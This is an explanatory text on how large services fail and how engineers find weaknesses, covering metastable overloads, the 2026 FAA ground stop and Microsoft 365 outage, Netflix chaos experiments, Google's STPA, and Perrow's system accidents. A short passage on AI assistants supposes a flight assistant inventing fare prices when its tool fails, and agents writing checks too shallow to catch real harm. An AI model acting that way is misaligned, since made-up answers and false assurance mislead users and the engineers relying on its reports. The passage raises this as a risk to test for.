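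Operators then readmit traffic in steps. This is more important after a restart, which usually empties the caches. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and its cache answers 95% of them, leaving 50 a second for a database that can handle 200. If the cache is empty, all 1,000 go to the database. Most queries then time out before their results reach the cache, so the cache stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded. Operators can avoid this by admitting at most 200 requests a second at first. When the cache can answer half of the requests, they can admit 400 a second, and when it can answer 80%, they can admit all 1,000. At each step, they wait for queues and error rates to settle, and return to the previous step if the queues grow.

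Operators should also readmit whole users rather than a random share of requests. If a page needs ten requests and the service admits 30% of requests at random, all ten get through only about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). If the service instead admits all requests from 30% of users, those users get a working site.

Clients also need to wait a random time before they retry. In the earlier example, 7,000 clients that retry exactly one second after a failure would send seven seconds' worth of work at once. The service has room for 300 extra requests a second, so the delays must be spread over at least 7,000 ÷ 300, or about 23 seconds. Delays don't reduce the number of retries if the overload outlasts them. Clients allowed three retries will still make all four attempts, so the service also needs a cap on retries.

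Spare capacity determines how quickly a backlog clears. A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second clears a backlog of 7,000 requests in about 23 seconds if it receives 700 new ones a second, but takes 140 seconds if it receives 950. Managers may see the unused 30% as waste because nobody needs it on most days.

Teams should also rehearse a cold start, in which they start a copy of the service with every server off and every cache empty. They learn how long the caches take to fill and in what order to start the parts. They may also find circular dependencies, such as a login service that needs a database which operators can start only after logging in.

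### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours because of an overloaded network. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the halt as a precaution. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports the rest of the agency's account. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Equipment on the network was making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports became unstable. The FAA's early findings pointed to sites in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router, and Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. About 12,462 flights were cancelled, though the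 ground stop didn't directly cause all of the cancellations.

The trigger has not been confirmed. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that on 1 December Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, called the installation the preliminary root cause. In Bedford's account, quoted in Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026), technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. On 13 November the router again had trouble configuring itself because of an undiscovered fault in the fibre-optic line. The technician "forced it through", which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

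A day after Bedford testified, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave senators a different explanation, saying that the contractor had misconfigured the router, which caused a "loop of data". L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the newly installed device, told Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*) that the device worked exactly as configured and did not fail. These accounts overlap, since a badly configured device can still work exactly as configured, but each company and official has a reason to prefer one version.

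*DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reports that none of the routers from 68 previous projects had behaved this way. Sixty-eight successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 4%. Duffy said in an interview that the work took place on a Friday afternoon because the FAA considered daytime maintenance at remote sites low-risk (Silverman, 2026, *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*).

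It isn't clear whether this was a metastable failure. If the El Dorado router kept sending messages until L3Harris cut it off, the trigger never went away, and this was an ordinary overload. If routers were responding to one another's messages, the flood could have continued without the router that started it. Duffy's word "loop" suggests the second explanation, and so does the trouble at Amarillo, where L3Harris had finished similar work weeks earlier. Blocking both sites would have ended the flood in either case. Investigators could find out by reproducing the flood on a test network and disconnecting only the El Dorado router.

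The ground stop reduced the number of aircraft that controllers had to guide with unreliable radar and radio while L3Harris looked for the source, but it did not reduce the load on the network. Duffy said the search took too long and that better monitoring could have shortened the halt. He also told senators the contractor's technicians in Arkansas weren't adequately equipped to monitor for problems.

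Afterwards the FAA turned off broadcasting on 69 routers. This was sensible while the trigger remained uncertain, because removing a feedback path protects against every trigger that would use it, while correcting only the El Dorado installation would protect against one. In 2009, a technician from Harris, later part of L3Harris, had misconfigured another router on the FAA's network, which delayed 820 flights.

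## Finding weaknesses before they cause an outage

The FAA did not learn how far trouble at two remote sites could spread until it had to stop flights across the country. Engineers can find such weaknesses earlier. In chaos engineering, they deliberately cause a fault in a running system and check whether the system copes. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they study a system's design and look for ways its controls could lead to an accident.

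### Switching off live servers

Netflix runs the software behind its streaming service on servers rented from Amazon, and these sometimes disappear without warning. Its engineers had built in spare copies but couldn't be sure that the spares would take over. Netflix (2011) compared this to carrying a spare tyre without knowing whether it is inflated. The company therefore wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen live servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix whatever breaks.

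In *Chaos Engineering*, Cameron describes a weakness that Chaos Monkey exposed at Netflix. An engineer had hand-patched a server that kept part of the company's network address settings up to date. When Chaos Monkey shut the server down, Amazon supplied a replacement without the patches, which caused an incident. The original server would have failed eventually anyway, perhaps at night.

Netflix also tested larger failures. Chaos Gorilla simulates the failure of an Amazon availability zone, which is a group of data centres, and Chaos Kong simulates the failure of a whole region. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirect users to other regions as if one had failed. Another tool, Latency Monkey, delayed messages between services. Hochstein (2018), who worked on Netflix's chaos team, recalls in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* that it was too dangerous to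 use. When he arrived, Netflix was using only Chaos Monkey, which had already exposed the weaknesses that shutting down single servers could reveal.

### One experiment, step by step

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned this practice into a method with four principles. Engineers should predict the system's normal behavior, use realistic faults, experiment on the live system, and automate the experiments so they can repeat them as the system changes. Netflix experiments on the live system because it can't build a complete copy, and even a good copy would have different users and settings. The method concentrates on error-handling code, which seldom runs on an ordinary day. The paper cites a study in which mishandling non-fatal errors caused 92% of catastrophic failures.

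Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain how Netflix would test its bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching:

1. **Define normal behavior.** Netflix counts how many videos start successfully each second. This number changes slowly and predictably over a day.
2. **Make a prediction.** If bookmarks fails, viewers will lose their place but can still watch, so the number of starts should not fall.
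3. **Form two groups.** Software randomly assigns 1% of users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group. The program that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers, so the software creates two extra servers for each group.
4. **Inject the fault.** A label on every request from the experimental group makes calls to bookmarks return an error. Other users' bookmarks keep working.
5. **Watch for harm.** Software counts successful and failed starts in both groups and reports them every second. If the experimental group does much worse, the experiment stops automatically.
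6. **Compare the groups.** The software ends the fault, removes the extra servers and tests whether the groups differed in video starts, errors or processor use.
7. **Fix and repeat.** If viewers couldn't start videos, engineers repair the fallback and run the experiment again.

Netflix's experiments are much like canary releases, with a deliberate fault in place of a new version, and Netflix uses the same software to analyze both. The experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. None may run while Netflix is moving users out of a failed region.

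### What the experiments found

Netflix's experiments revealed incorrectly set timeouts and services that mattered more to viewers than their owners had believed. One experiment added about 900 milliseconds to calls that a program made through a small pool of threads, each of which handles one call at a time. The program ran out of threads and served its fallback instead. A pool of ten threads, for example, can make 200 calls a second if each takes 50 milliseconds, but only about ten if each takes 950. The timeout was much longer than nearly all normal calls needed, so the engineers shortened it. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the pool in the example could attempt 100 calls a second even when the other service was slow.

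Basiri and colleagues don't report how many weaknesses they found or whether outages became rarer. The best evidence of benefit comes from an unplanned test in September 2014, when Amazon restarted about 10% of its cloud servers to install a security patch. According to InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014), the restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of them did not come back. Netflix's software replaced all 22 with little human help, and the service had no downtime. Netflix had written that software so that it could use Chaos Monkey on these databases, which it started doing a year before the restart.

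Netflix's drills had removed a third of its machines at once, but never a tenth of them one by one over several days, as happened here. The preparation therefore helped with an event that nobody had planned for. But Netflix also kept three copies of all its data and restarted one server in advance to see what would happen, so the drills were only part of the reason it coped. TechRepublic's *AWS outage* reports a similar success during a failure of an Amazon database service, quoting a Netflix spokesman who said the company had avoided any "significant impact".

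Wider reviews don't establish whether chaos experiments help. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 sources and describes wide use at technology companies and in finance and healthcare, but wide use doesn't show that the method works. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them from the websites of companies that sell products. These companies have little reason to publish experiments that found nothing. A better test would compare outages at similar services with and without chaos experiments.

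### Drills for people

Google's site reliability engineers began Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It tests staff and procedures as well as machines. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes a drill that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California. The organizers took down a data centre and disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had planned to move their services to their office workstations, which were now unreachable too. Engineers elsewhere had to take over the alerts, but the system for redirecting alerts depended on the failed data centre.

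In Google's first drill, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found it the next time, and the organizers discovered that the line held only 40. In another drill, a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators while the usual approvers were unreachable. The staff didn't know where to find the company's procedure for emergency spending, and an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

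These problems would be hard to find by studying the software. But the drills occupy hundreds of people for several days, and some have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google Cloud says the company tries to spare users by running tests on capacity it doesn't need at the time.

### What experiments miss

A chaos experiment tests only the faults that someone has thought of and can imitate. One Netflix experiment made a service unavailable by having it return errors, and the rest of the system coped. Later, the service became unavailable in a way the experiment had not tested. All of its servers disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them, and this caused an incident.

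Engineers also can't try every combination of faults, although such combinations cause what Perrow called system accidents. Netflix's software generates three faults for each dependency: an outright failure, a delay just short of the timeout, and a delay just beyond it. With 100 dependencies, that makes 300 experiments. If each takes half an hour and two can run at once, a team can finish 32 in an eight-hour day and all 300 in about two weeks. At that rate, testing the 44,550 ways to combine faults in two different dependencies would take more than five years, and testing the roughly 4.4 million ways to combine faults in three would take more than 500 years. Changes to the system would make the early results obsolete long before the tests were finished.

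A fault can affect a small share of users without noticeably changing the totals. Suppose 0.1% of viewers use a certain brand of television and a fault stops all of them from watching. If the control and experimental groups would each normally start 10,000 videos during an experiment, the experimental group will start about ten fewer. Chance alone typically makes the two groups differ by about 140. Including more of these viewers in the experiment would make the problem visible, but Netflix was reluctant to expose more of them to the fault.

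Other experiments are too dangerous to run. Netflix's software won't generate an outright failure for a dependency that has no fallback, and Google exempts services that it already knows would fail a test. These limits are sensible because engineers don't need an experiment to confirm a known weakness, but exempting a service can leave its unknown weaknesses unexamined. Engineers also can't test a privacy control by exposing real customers' messages to strangers, or safely test data recovery by deleting the only copy of someone's data.

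The tools that inject faults can also fail. Limiting an experiment to chosen users takes extra code, which Netflix put in a library that all its applications share. Hochstein shows an error log from a crash that occurred while this code was checking whether to inject a fault. He concludes that safety adds complexity, much as Perrow found that safeguards create new ways to fail.

### Letting language models run the experiments

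Netflix first invited its teams to design their own experiments, but few did so regularly. It then built software that chose experiments automatically, using criteria such as whether a fallback existed and had worked before. A specialist still had to check each apparent weakness, because false alarms would have made teams distrust the experiments. Basiri and colleagues describe this work as time-consuming and tedious.

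More recent systems use language models for much of the work. *ChaosEater* (2025) describes such a system for Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many machines. AI agents write scripts that check for normal behavior, choose faults and schedule an experiment in three stages. The scripts run before the fault, in some cases during it, and afterwards to confirm that the system has recovered. Ordinary software carries out the schedule. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) explains that if the prediction fails, the agents use a summary of the timeline to look for the cause. When the system's configuration changes, the agents adjust the experiment but keep the experiment's purpose.

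Such agents could make experiments affordable for companies that can't employ Netflix's team of four. They could also create false confidence. If an agent writes a script that checks only whether an online shop's servers respond, the experiment will pass even if customers can't pay. A person who knows the business should therefore approve the definition of normal behavior, even if agents do the rest.

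Engineers can use the same method on an AI assistant, but they need different measures. Suppose a team makes the flight assistant's fare search fail for 1% of users and predicts that the assistant will tell those users it can't look up fares. If the model invents prices instead, users will still get prompt answers, and the usual measures will show no harm. To catch this, the team would have to count answers that contain a price no tool supplied. It should also replace the real booking tool with an imitation so that the experiment can't buy real tickets.

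### Treating accidents as a loss of control

STPA doesn't require a running system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of Perrow's critics, based it on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system are inadequate, whether or not any part breaks. Google first used STPA in 2020.

Engineers begin by drawing the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a program or a person) takes control actions to change a process and receives feedback about the state of that process. A thermostat, for example, controls a boiler and measures the air temperature. If it hangs above a radiator, it may get the wrong feedback, registering 22°C in a room at 16°C, and keep the boiler off even though every part works.

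A hazard state is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. For example, a cold room with water pipes is in a hazard state if the weather may turn freezing, because the pipes could burst. A system can stay in a hazard state for weeks without harm, which gives people time to notice and correct it.

Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, work through an engineer's decision to roll back a faulty release. They first list the losses they want to prevent, such as lost revenue, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a service that returns errors. After drawing the control loop, they look for control actions that would be unsafe. STPA recognizes four kinds:

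| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | The service returns errors and the engineer doesn't roll back |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | The engineer returns to a version that no longer works with the rest of the system |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer rolls back long after the errors begin |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The service stays on the old version after that version starts returning errors |

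For each unsafe action, the engineers then ask how it could happen. In the first example, the fault may lie in the decision, because developers and reliability engineers share responsibility for answering alerts and each group expects the other to respond. It may lie in the feedback, if the alert goes to the wrong team. The engineer may order a rollback that never reaches the service because another release in progress blocks it. Or the order may reach the service but have no effect, because the old version needs another service that someone has since switched off. By asking these questions, engineers examine parts of the system they might otherwise have overlooked.

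### The quota that shrank

Google's 2021 outage, in which a program cut a critical service's computing quota, shows why feedback matters. In a USENIX article, Falzone and Treynor Sloss analyze the program as a controller. Its control action is to lower a service's quota when the service consistently uses less than that quota, and its feedback is a measurement of the service's use. Cutting a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe action of the second kind in the table, so the analysis yields the safety requirement that the program must never do this.

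The engineers then asked how it could happen. Several data collectors supplied the usage figures, and complicated software combined them. If the result was too low, the program would work as designed and cut the quota to match. Google had worked hard to calculate quotas correctly but understood the usage data less well.

In the outage, the program held the cut for weeks as a precaution but notified nobody. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same outage and gives the delay as 30 days. There were signs of the coming cut, but no engineer was monitoring them.

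The delay was a safeguard, but it gave the service's owners no feedback. It would have prevented the outage if the program had also sent them a message. The case illustrates STPA well but is weak evidence that the method predicts outages, because the engineers who describe the analysis already knew what had gone wrong.

### What Google found with STPA

A better example comes from Google Maps, where engineers used STPA on a system they had not yet built. The system would receive lists of closed roads from an outside source and mark the closures on the map. It would compare each new list with the previous one and send only the differences to the map.

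Suppose the second list adds 25th Street, but the attempt to mark it on the map fails. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no difference between the two lists and never tries again. Google Maps then sends drivers down a closed street, perhaps into a parade. The design worked only if the map matched the previous list. The fix was to compare each new list with the closures actually on the map.

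Theo Klein, who led the analysis, said in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that the developers had been ready to launch this design. The group found three flaws in the first hour and a half. Five engineers eventually found seven after examining only about 20% of the system's control structure. Their combined work took about 27 hours, including correcting the design document. Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the problems after launch would have taken months.

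Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA analyses of some of Google's most complex systems identified hundreds of scenarios that could lead to losses, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. That is little work if even a few of the scenarios would have caused major outages. But they don't say how many were likely to occur, how many the teams already knew about, or how many losses the analyses failed to anticipate. Treynor Sloss also founded SRE and is promoting STPA as its future.

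In the Maps case, reviewers using STPA found flaws in a design that the developers had already approved. This is the closest Google's accounts come to comparing STPA with another method. The result favors STPA, but the STPA review also had more time and an enthusiastic leader. A fairer trial would give two similar groups the same design and number of hours, and have only one group use STPA.

Google has adapted the method for commercial software. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, said in the same podcast that engineers using MIT's version are expected to solve every problem they find, as they would for a nuclear plant. Google rarely completes an analysis, because the first fifth usually produces enough work. Its engineers consider how many ways each loss could happen and how much it would cost to prevent. They don't rank losses by probability, which they consider too hard to estimate.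 This approach is practical, but an unfinished analysis can't show that a system is safe. That limitation matters most for losses that Google gives an error budget of zero.

STPA has also been hard to spread. Holthaus writes that only about half of the people who registered for the first three-day workshop attended, and that most participants enjoyed the training but never tried the method on their own systems. Google has since turned to short recorded lessons with homework. It was still teaching the method to other companies' engineers in March 2026, when Klein, Barroso and Holthaus offered an afternoon of group exercises (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026).

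### What each method finds

Chaos experiments reveal differences between the system engineers think they have and the one that is running. An STPA diagram of a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes and includes only what the people making it know. It would probably omit a server that someone had patched by hand, or a conference line that holds 40 callers. Even if a diagram included Netflix's thread pool, engineers would still need to know how slow a call could become before the pool ran out of threads.

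STPA can find missing requirements and missing feedback before anyone writes the program. It can also examine losses that nobody would risk causing in an experiment. A half-hour chaos experiment on the quota program would have shown a healthy service, because the harm came weeks later. Engineers could have fed the program a false usage figure and shortened the delay, but they would have thought to do so only if they already suspected the data.

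Fault-injection experiments can also find losses in which every component works as intended, although Snover said he knew of no method other than STPA that did. Netflix's experiment exposed a timeout and a thread pool that each followed their settings but worked badly together. Engineers can use STPA to choose which faults are worth injecting, then run an experiment to see whether the remedy works. For the road closures, they could make one update fail in a test copy of the map and check that the next list restores the closure.

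## Judging whether a large outage was a system accident

Experiments and hazard analyses miss some weaknesses, and occasionally one of these takes down a service that millions of people use. Engineers then have to decide whether the outage was what Perrow called a system accident, in which several failures interact unexpectedly, or a component failure accident. The answer affects what they should repair. After a component failure accident, they can fix the component and release the next change more carefully. After a system accident, the other parts can still interact in new ways even if one is fixed, so a simpler or more loosely coupled design may help more.

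### Five questions for an incident report

Perrow wrote about reactors, ships and aircraft, not cloud services, but his theory suggests five questions that a reader can put to a company's account of an outage:

- Did several separate conditions have to meet?
- Was each condition ordinary by itself, meaning that the service could normally cope with it?
- Did protective automation spread the harm?
- Could the operators understand what was happening in time to limit it?
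- Did containment hold, so that a failure in one region stayed there?

Counting the conditions that contributed to an outage does little to show whether it was a system accident. It is more useful to ask whether the same trigger would have caused the service to fail on an ordinary day, without the other conditions. If so, the trigger was enough to cause the failure, and the other conditions only affected how the damage spread.

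Failed containment and automation that spreads harm are signs of tight coupling, which makes an accident large without making it a system accident. A dam failure, for example, can flood a whole valley and still have a simple cause. The main evidence for a system accident is that separate, ordinary conditions combined and that the result confused the people in charge.

### How Microsoft 365 failed

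On 12 November 2026, users around the world lost access to their email on Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, for most of a day. Connections to Exchange Online pass through a group of servers called the network gateway. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft had installed a Windows fix with a hidden defect on these servers in July.

The defect involved a lock, which lets one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under heavy traffic, so many tasks waited for the same lock that the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer servers, which have more processor cores and so more tasks competing. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores and didn't reveal the problem.

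Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks and saw no problems, according to passages from its preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months. A staged release tests a change only under the traffic that happens to arrive, and none of that traffic exposed the defect.

The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together triggered the defect: reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, and the daily peak in North America. Teams had used a separate gateway until a failover about 15 hours before the outage. Nearly 14% of the shared gateway's capacity was out of service. If traffic spreads evenly, each remaining server carries 1 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.16 times, its usual load before any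 Teams traffic is added.

After Teams moved, isolated servers began to fail in some regions. Many more locked up during the American peak. Software redirected their users to healthy servers, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. If total traffic had stayed the same, each server still working would have received more than five times its normal traffic.

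Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region from reaching others, but the partitions didn't contain this one because of "a separate issue", which the preliminary report didn't explain. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) traces the spread using data that the monitoring company Kentik gathered from broadband providers. Exchange traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, at about 17:33 UTC, and in most of the United States and Canada within the next eight minutes. It had fallen in London, Brazil and India by 17:52, and then fell in Mexico, the American West Coast and Singapore. It was almost midnight in India and about 2 a.m. in Singapore, so local demand is unlikely to have overwhelmed the servers there. This fits Microsoft's explanation that redirected traffic carried the failure from server to server.

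Restarting servers didn't help, because Outlook programs and phones kept trying to connect, and the waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they returned. Within an hour, responses from Microsoft had fallen about 73% below their expected level, while connection attempts rose as much as 68% above theirs. The attempts eased overnight but the responses stayed low, which suggests the failure had become metastable.

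Microsoft's usual ways of withdrawing a change were little use against one that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code, and they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November. They brought servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe.

### When the outage began and ended

Accounts of the outage's length differ by about six hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the times from Microsoft's final report. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, describes the effect on a single customer.

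| What it measures | Start (UTC, 12 November) | End (UTC, 13 November) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users, according to Microsoft | 16:20 | 16:10 | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| Collapse of Exchange traffic, according to Infoblox | 17:35 | About 11:20 | About 17 hours 45 minutes |
| Loss of email at Redmond's organization | 16:20 | About 10:00 | Nearly 18 hours |

Microsoft's period starts when its engineers received an alert that something was harming Exchange Online and ends when the service recovered. The company watched the service for another 12 hours and declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November. Infoblox's period starts later, because a fault can affect some users well before total traffic collapses, and it also ends earlier. Infoblox describes 11:20 as the return to normal in one passage, but its data shows service coming back in waves from that time, and Office Watch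 reports that webmail was not back to normal worldwide until 14:17. So 11:20 is better read as the start of the recovery. Redmond took the start time from Microsoft's records and used the time when email began to arrive again as the end.

These figures don't count failed requests, so they don't measure the availability that a particular customer experienced. But the difference between the two start times shows that engineers had about 75 minutes between the alert and the worldwide collapse.

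### Whether the Microsoft outage was a system accident

The outage needed several conditions to occur together. The defect had done no visible harm for three months, and Microsoft states that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak were together within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. It's less certain that the outage needed all three of these other conditions. Microsoft wrote in its preliminary report that the missing capacity "had no impact on its own", but the service might still have failed with full capacity. Engineers could test this by replaying that day's traffic on a test gateway and leaving out one condition at a time.

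Each of the three was also ordinary. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, while the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. A large service has to cope with either, but the difference matters for Perrow's definition, which requires multiple failures. If maintenance was the cause, the only failures in the gateway were the July defect and the unexplained problem with the partitions, so the outage only just meets the definition. This fits the complaint by Dulac and colleagues that the definition is too narrow.

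Protective automation clearly spread the harm. The Teams failover was a precaution, but it added load to the one gateway that Exchange Online could not leave "for scale reasons". Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could switch to other network paths during the outage. Redirecting users away from dead servers, another standard precaution, overloaded the remaining servers.

The operators were slow to understand the failure. They saw high load, which could have meant that more people were using the service. By 19:20 UTC, three hours after the alert, they had worked out that total traffic hadn't risen and that the load came from servers dropping out. In a status post collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), Microsoft wrote that a core process on the affected servers was becoming overwhelmed and that its actions had not helped as much as it expected. Much as at Three Mile Island, the readings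 were accurate but easy to misread. Isolated servers had been failing for hours, which gave the engineers some warning, but they had little reason to connect those failures with a change that had run for three months without trouble.

A simpler account of the outage is that Microsoft released a defect after testing on weaker machines than those in service, and had no quick way to undo the release. Traffic tends to grow, so a busy day would probably have triggered the defect eventually. The choice of test machines could count as the kind of large, avoidable mistake that led Perrow to class Chernobyl as a component failure accident.

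This description explains why servers locked up, but not why the failure reached Singapore or why email stayed down until the next day. If the partitions had worked, the same defect might have disrupted one region for an hour or two. The defect was an ordinary software fault, but the outage's spread and duration therefore made it a system accident. Removing the defect was necessary, but the larger risk was that Exchange Online had only one gateway and that the precautions around it could overload it.

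### Four other outages

The same questions give different answers for four earlier outages that were about as well known.

| Outage | What set it off | Would it have happened on an ordinary day? | Better read as |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | A delayed program applied an old plan | Probably not | System accident |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy data with blank fields | Yes | One bad change with poor containment |
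| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A change to database permissions | Yes | One bad change with poor containment |
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command | Yes | One bad change with poor containment, though less clearly |

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a name into network addresses. Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* retells Amazon's account of how its entry in the directory disappeared. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers users should reach. Three identical programs, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. They run in separate groups of data centres so that the service doesn't depend on any one of them. The failure had five steps:

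1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the active one, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor caught up and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the active one.
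5. This left DynamoDB's entry for one region empty, and the inconsistent records kept every Enactor from applying a new plan.

No component broke. The spare Enactors made the conflict possible, and a normally useful clean-up routine removed the addresses. The old plan would have done no harm if the delay had been slightly shorter or the clean-up had run at another time. Of the five outages, this is the best example of interactive complexity, but it counts as a system accident only if the definition covers accidents in which the parts work as designed. The failure was contained in the narrow sense that only one region lost its entry, but products across the internet relied on that region.

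The Google Cloud outage was much simpler. Blank fields in policy data crashed the program that checks customers' quotas, because its code lacked proper error handling. The program restarted and crashed again in every region. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the code also had no feature flag to control its release. The same data would have caused the same crash on any day. Google also reported that its engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, so they weren't confused for long. Releasing the data more slowly would have limited the damage to one region.

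Cloudflare's case is less obvious. The outage took thousands of sites fully or partly offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Cloudflare reported that a change in database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which produced an oversized version of the data file it uses to recognize automated visitors. The oversized file crashed the software that carries customers' traffic. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the service kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file alternated.

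Their confusion is typical of a system accident. But each step caused the next, and the permission change would have started that chain on any day. If Cloudflare had sent the new file to a few servers first, or had kept using the old file when the new one was too large, most customers would probably have noticed nothing.

Facebook's outage is the hardest of these to classify. According to the company's report, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to measure the capacity of the network between its data centres. The command disconnected the whole network. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers were set to withdraw from the internet whenever they couldn't reach the data centres. They withdrew, and people's devices could no longer find Facebook. The outage also disabled tools that engineers needed for the repair, and some engineers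 had to travel to the data centres.

The outage involved two separate failures, the command and the faulty audit, and a protective measure added to the harm. However, the audit bug was already present, so the same command would have disconnected the network on any day until someone fixed it. The later trouble with DNS and repair tools slowed the recovery, and is evidence of tight coupling more than of conditions that happened to coincide.

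### How common system accidents are

Five famous outages can't show how often system accidents happen. The largest public study of cloud outages, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016) by Gunawi and colleagues, examined 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, using 1,247 news stories and public incident reports. Upgrades were the most common known cause, at 16%, just ahead of network problems and software bugs.

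Gunawi and colleagues asked why services with so much redundancy still went down, and concluded that spare machines aren't enough. Software must also detect the failure, the switch to the spare must work, and the spare must be sound. A flaw at any of these points can turn a small failure into an outage. Such an outage already involves two failures, the second in a safeguard, as Perrow would expect.

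The study doesn't show how many of the 597 outages were system accidents, because it sorted them by cause. Microsoft's outage could appear in such a list as an upgrade, a bug or an overload, and none of those labels would show that several conditions had combined. Many of the public accounts gave no cause, and reporters mostly cover outages that affect many people.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a research firm, in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, estimates that a high-impact outage costs an average of $1.85 million an hour. Such costs give companies a reason to investigate outages, but they don't show whether an outage was a system accident, because a simple mistake can cost as much as a complicated one.

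Haranas's list also includes several outages with simple explanations. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. In March, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the Middle East. In October, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, and a misconfigured power controller made the outage worse. The London outage fits a pattern that Gunawi and colleagues describe, in which something fails and the safeguard against that failure is also faulty. The list is a journalist's selection, not a random sample, but it's consistent with Perrow's view that component failure accidents are much more common than system accidents.

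### The objection from hindsight

One objection to calling an outage a system accident is that any outage can look like one in hindsight. An investigator works backwards from the failure and finds several conditions that were harmless alone, but doesn't see the days when similar conditions came together and nothing happened. Companies may also prefer this explanation because blaming a combination of conditions sounds better than admitting they released a bug.

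The amount of detail in a report also affects the answer. Hochstein, quoted on the blog Elezea, points out that companies usually publish less about an outage than they could, because details invite accusations of poor engineering. A short report is likely to make an outage look like one bad change, while a long report on a similar outage will make it look like a system accident. A company may also leave out causes that embarrass it. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, thinks a company of Microsoft's size and importance can't be trusted to be self-critical enough. Heer says it is early to speculate but finds it plausible that recent layoffs and a shift towards AI-based development contributed to the outage. If they did and Microsoft left them out of its report, the five questions would not uncover them.

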